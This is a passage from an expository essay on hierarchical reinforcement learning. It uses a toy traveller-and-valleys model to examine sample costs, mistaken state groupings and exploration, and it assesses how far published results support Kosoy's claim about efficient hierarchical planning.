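A traveller who has to discover the valleys for herself gets little information about the slow level. To estimate the probability of a move to within about 10 per cent, she needs to see it about a hundred times. If she chooses each action by tossing a coin, she will see a hundred moves from field to pass in about 800 steps. A hundred crossings from A to B take about 22,000 steps, even if she always heads for the pass. If the next level up were a hundred times slower, seeing a hundred moves there would take over two million steps.

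She may not need such accurate estimates to choose a plan. With the original wages, she would wrongly stay at work in A only if she thought the pass in A was more than 17 times harder to cross than the pass in B. If the field in B paid 1.3, this figure would fall to 1.7, but the mistake would then reduce her average reward by less than 3 per cent. So a shortage of samples is often a bigger problem for discovering another valley than for deciding whether to go there.

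An incorrect division can do more damage. Suppose the pass in valley A leads to valley B or C with equal probability, and the passes in B and C both lead back to A. The fields in A, B and C yield 1, 3 and 0. The best plan is to head for the pass when in A or C and to work the fields when in B, which yields an average of about 2.04.

A learner that treats B and C as one metastate, "abroad", gives them a single slow value. That value is about 125 higher than A's, so the upper level applies a penalty of 1.25 for each step the traveller takes at the pass in C. She therefore stays in a field that pays nothing, and her average reward falls to about 1.23. More experience wouldn't correct this if the learner kept the same division, because its estimate of the average wage abroad is already accurate.

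The division a learner finds can also depend on how it explores. In Bouvrie and Maggioni's method, which places count as bottlenecks generally depends on the policy that produces the movements. They suggest using a policy that explores thoroughly, such as one that chooses actions at random, but a random policy may reach distant places very rarely.

Knowing what to look for can reduce the work. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) studies learners that must work out how *n* subgoals depend on one another. If the final subgoal depends on only a few others, the work grows in proportion to log² *n* for methods that concentrate on those few, compared with at least *n*² for an untargeted method. This is encouraging, but learning how subgoals are related is different from finding metastates in unlabelled experience.

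Kosoy's password problem also arises in a hierarchy. Suppose only one leaf in the twenty-level tree has a reward. Each level needs at most two types of fork, one with the reward below it and one without, so a planner that knows the reward's location has at most 40 different problems to solve. A learner that doesn't know the location must search the leaves one by one.

*Bilinear Classes* (2021) uses a similar binary tree to prove that some learning problems require a number of samples exponential in the depth, unless we make an assumption about how much there is to learn. The bound from Wen and colleagues avoids this problem because their learner already knows which parts are alike and therefore which one is different. Jonsson and colleagues' learner knows the rewards from the start. These guarantees therefore assume the information that is missing from the puzzle.

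Traps are a further obstacle because they rule out a useful regret bound, and slow levels come close to being traps even when every move is reversible. An accidental crossing from B to A reduces the traveller's total reward by about 260, and would reduce it by about 2,600 if crossings were ten times rarer. At a level where returning takes longer than the agent will exist, the move is irreversible in practice. Experiments at the slow level therefore lose more reward as the gap between the speeds widens.

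### How much of the claim is established

The main ideas have been proved for planning with two levels. Singular perturbation theory can be used to show that the two-level plan is nearly optimal when crossings are rare enough, and Wen and colleagues show how repetition can reduce the computation that planning requires. Neither result establishes the claim for a whole tree, because the planner must keep the number of behaviours from growing too large as it moves up.

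Suppose each valley offers two useful behaviours. A country with two valleys offers four combinations, and a region with two such countries offers sixteen. After six levels, there are more than four billion. Most of these will never be the best choice, so the planner could keep only those that are best for some transition bonus. If a region has one neighbour, the combinations it keeps lie along a single curve of reward against exit rate, and a modest number of them may approximate the curve well. With many neighbours, the number needed can grow exponentially. The mapping that Kosoy assumed in 2021 would avoid this work by supplying the answer in advance.

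Errors also accumulate. If each of twenty levels lost 1 per cent of the remaining reward, the whole plan would lose about 18 per cent. A proof of Kosoy's polynomial-time claim would need to show that errors in the exit rates don't grow as they pass up the hierarchy. It would also need to limit the number of neighbours or find a compact way to describe the behaviours, perhaps by using polytopes directly. With few types of fork and few neighbours, the claim is plausible, but the published results don't yet prove it.

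The hope that the hierarchy makes learning easier has much less support. Because of cases like the hidden leaf, any guarantee needs a further assumption, such as clues that lead the learner towards the reward. The proofs that hierarchical learning needs less experience assume that the division is already known and that the learner can start again after every episode. Without a known division or restarts, a learner would have to find the slow crossings itself and suffer the consequences of each mistake until it could cross back.
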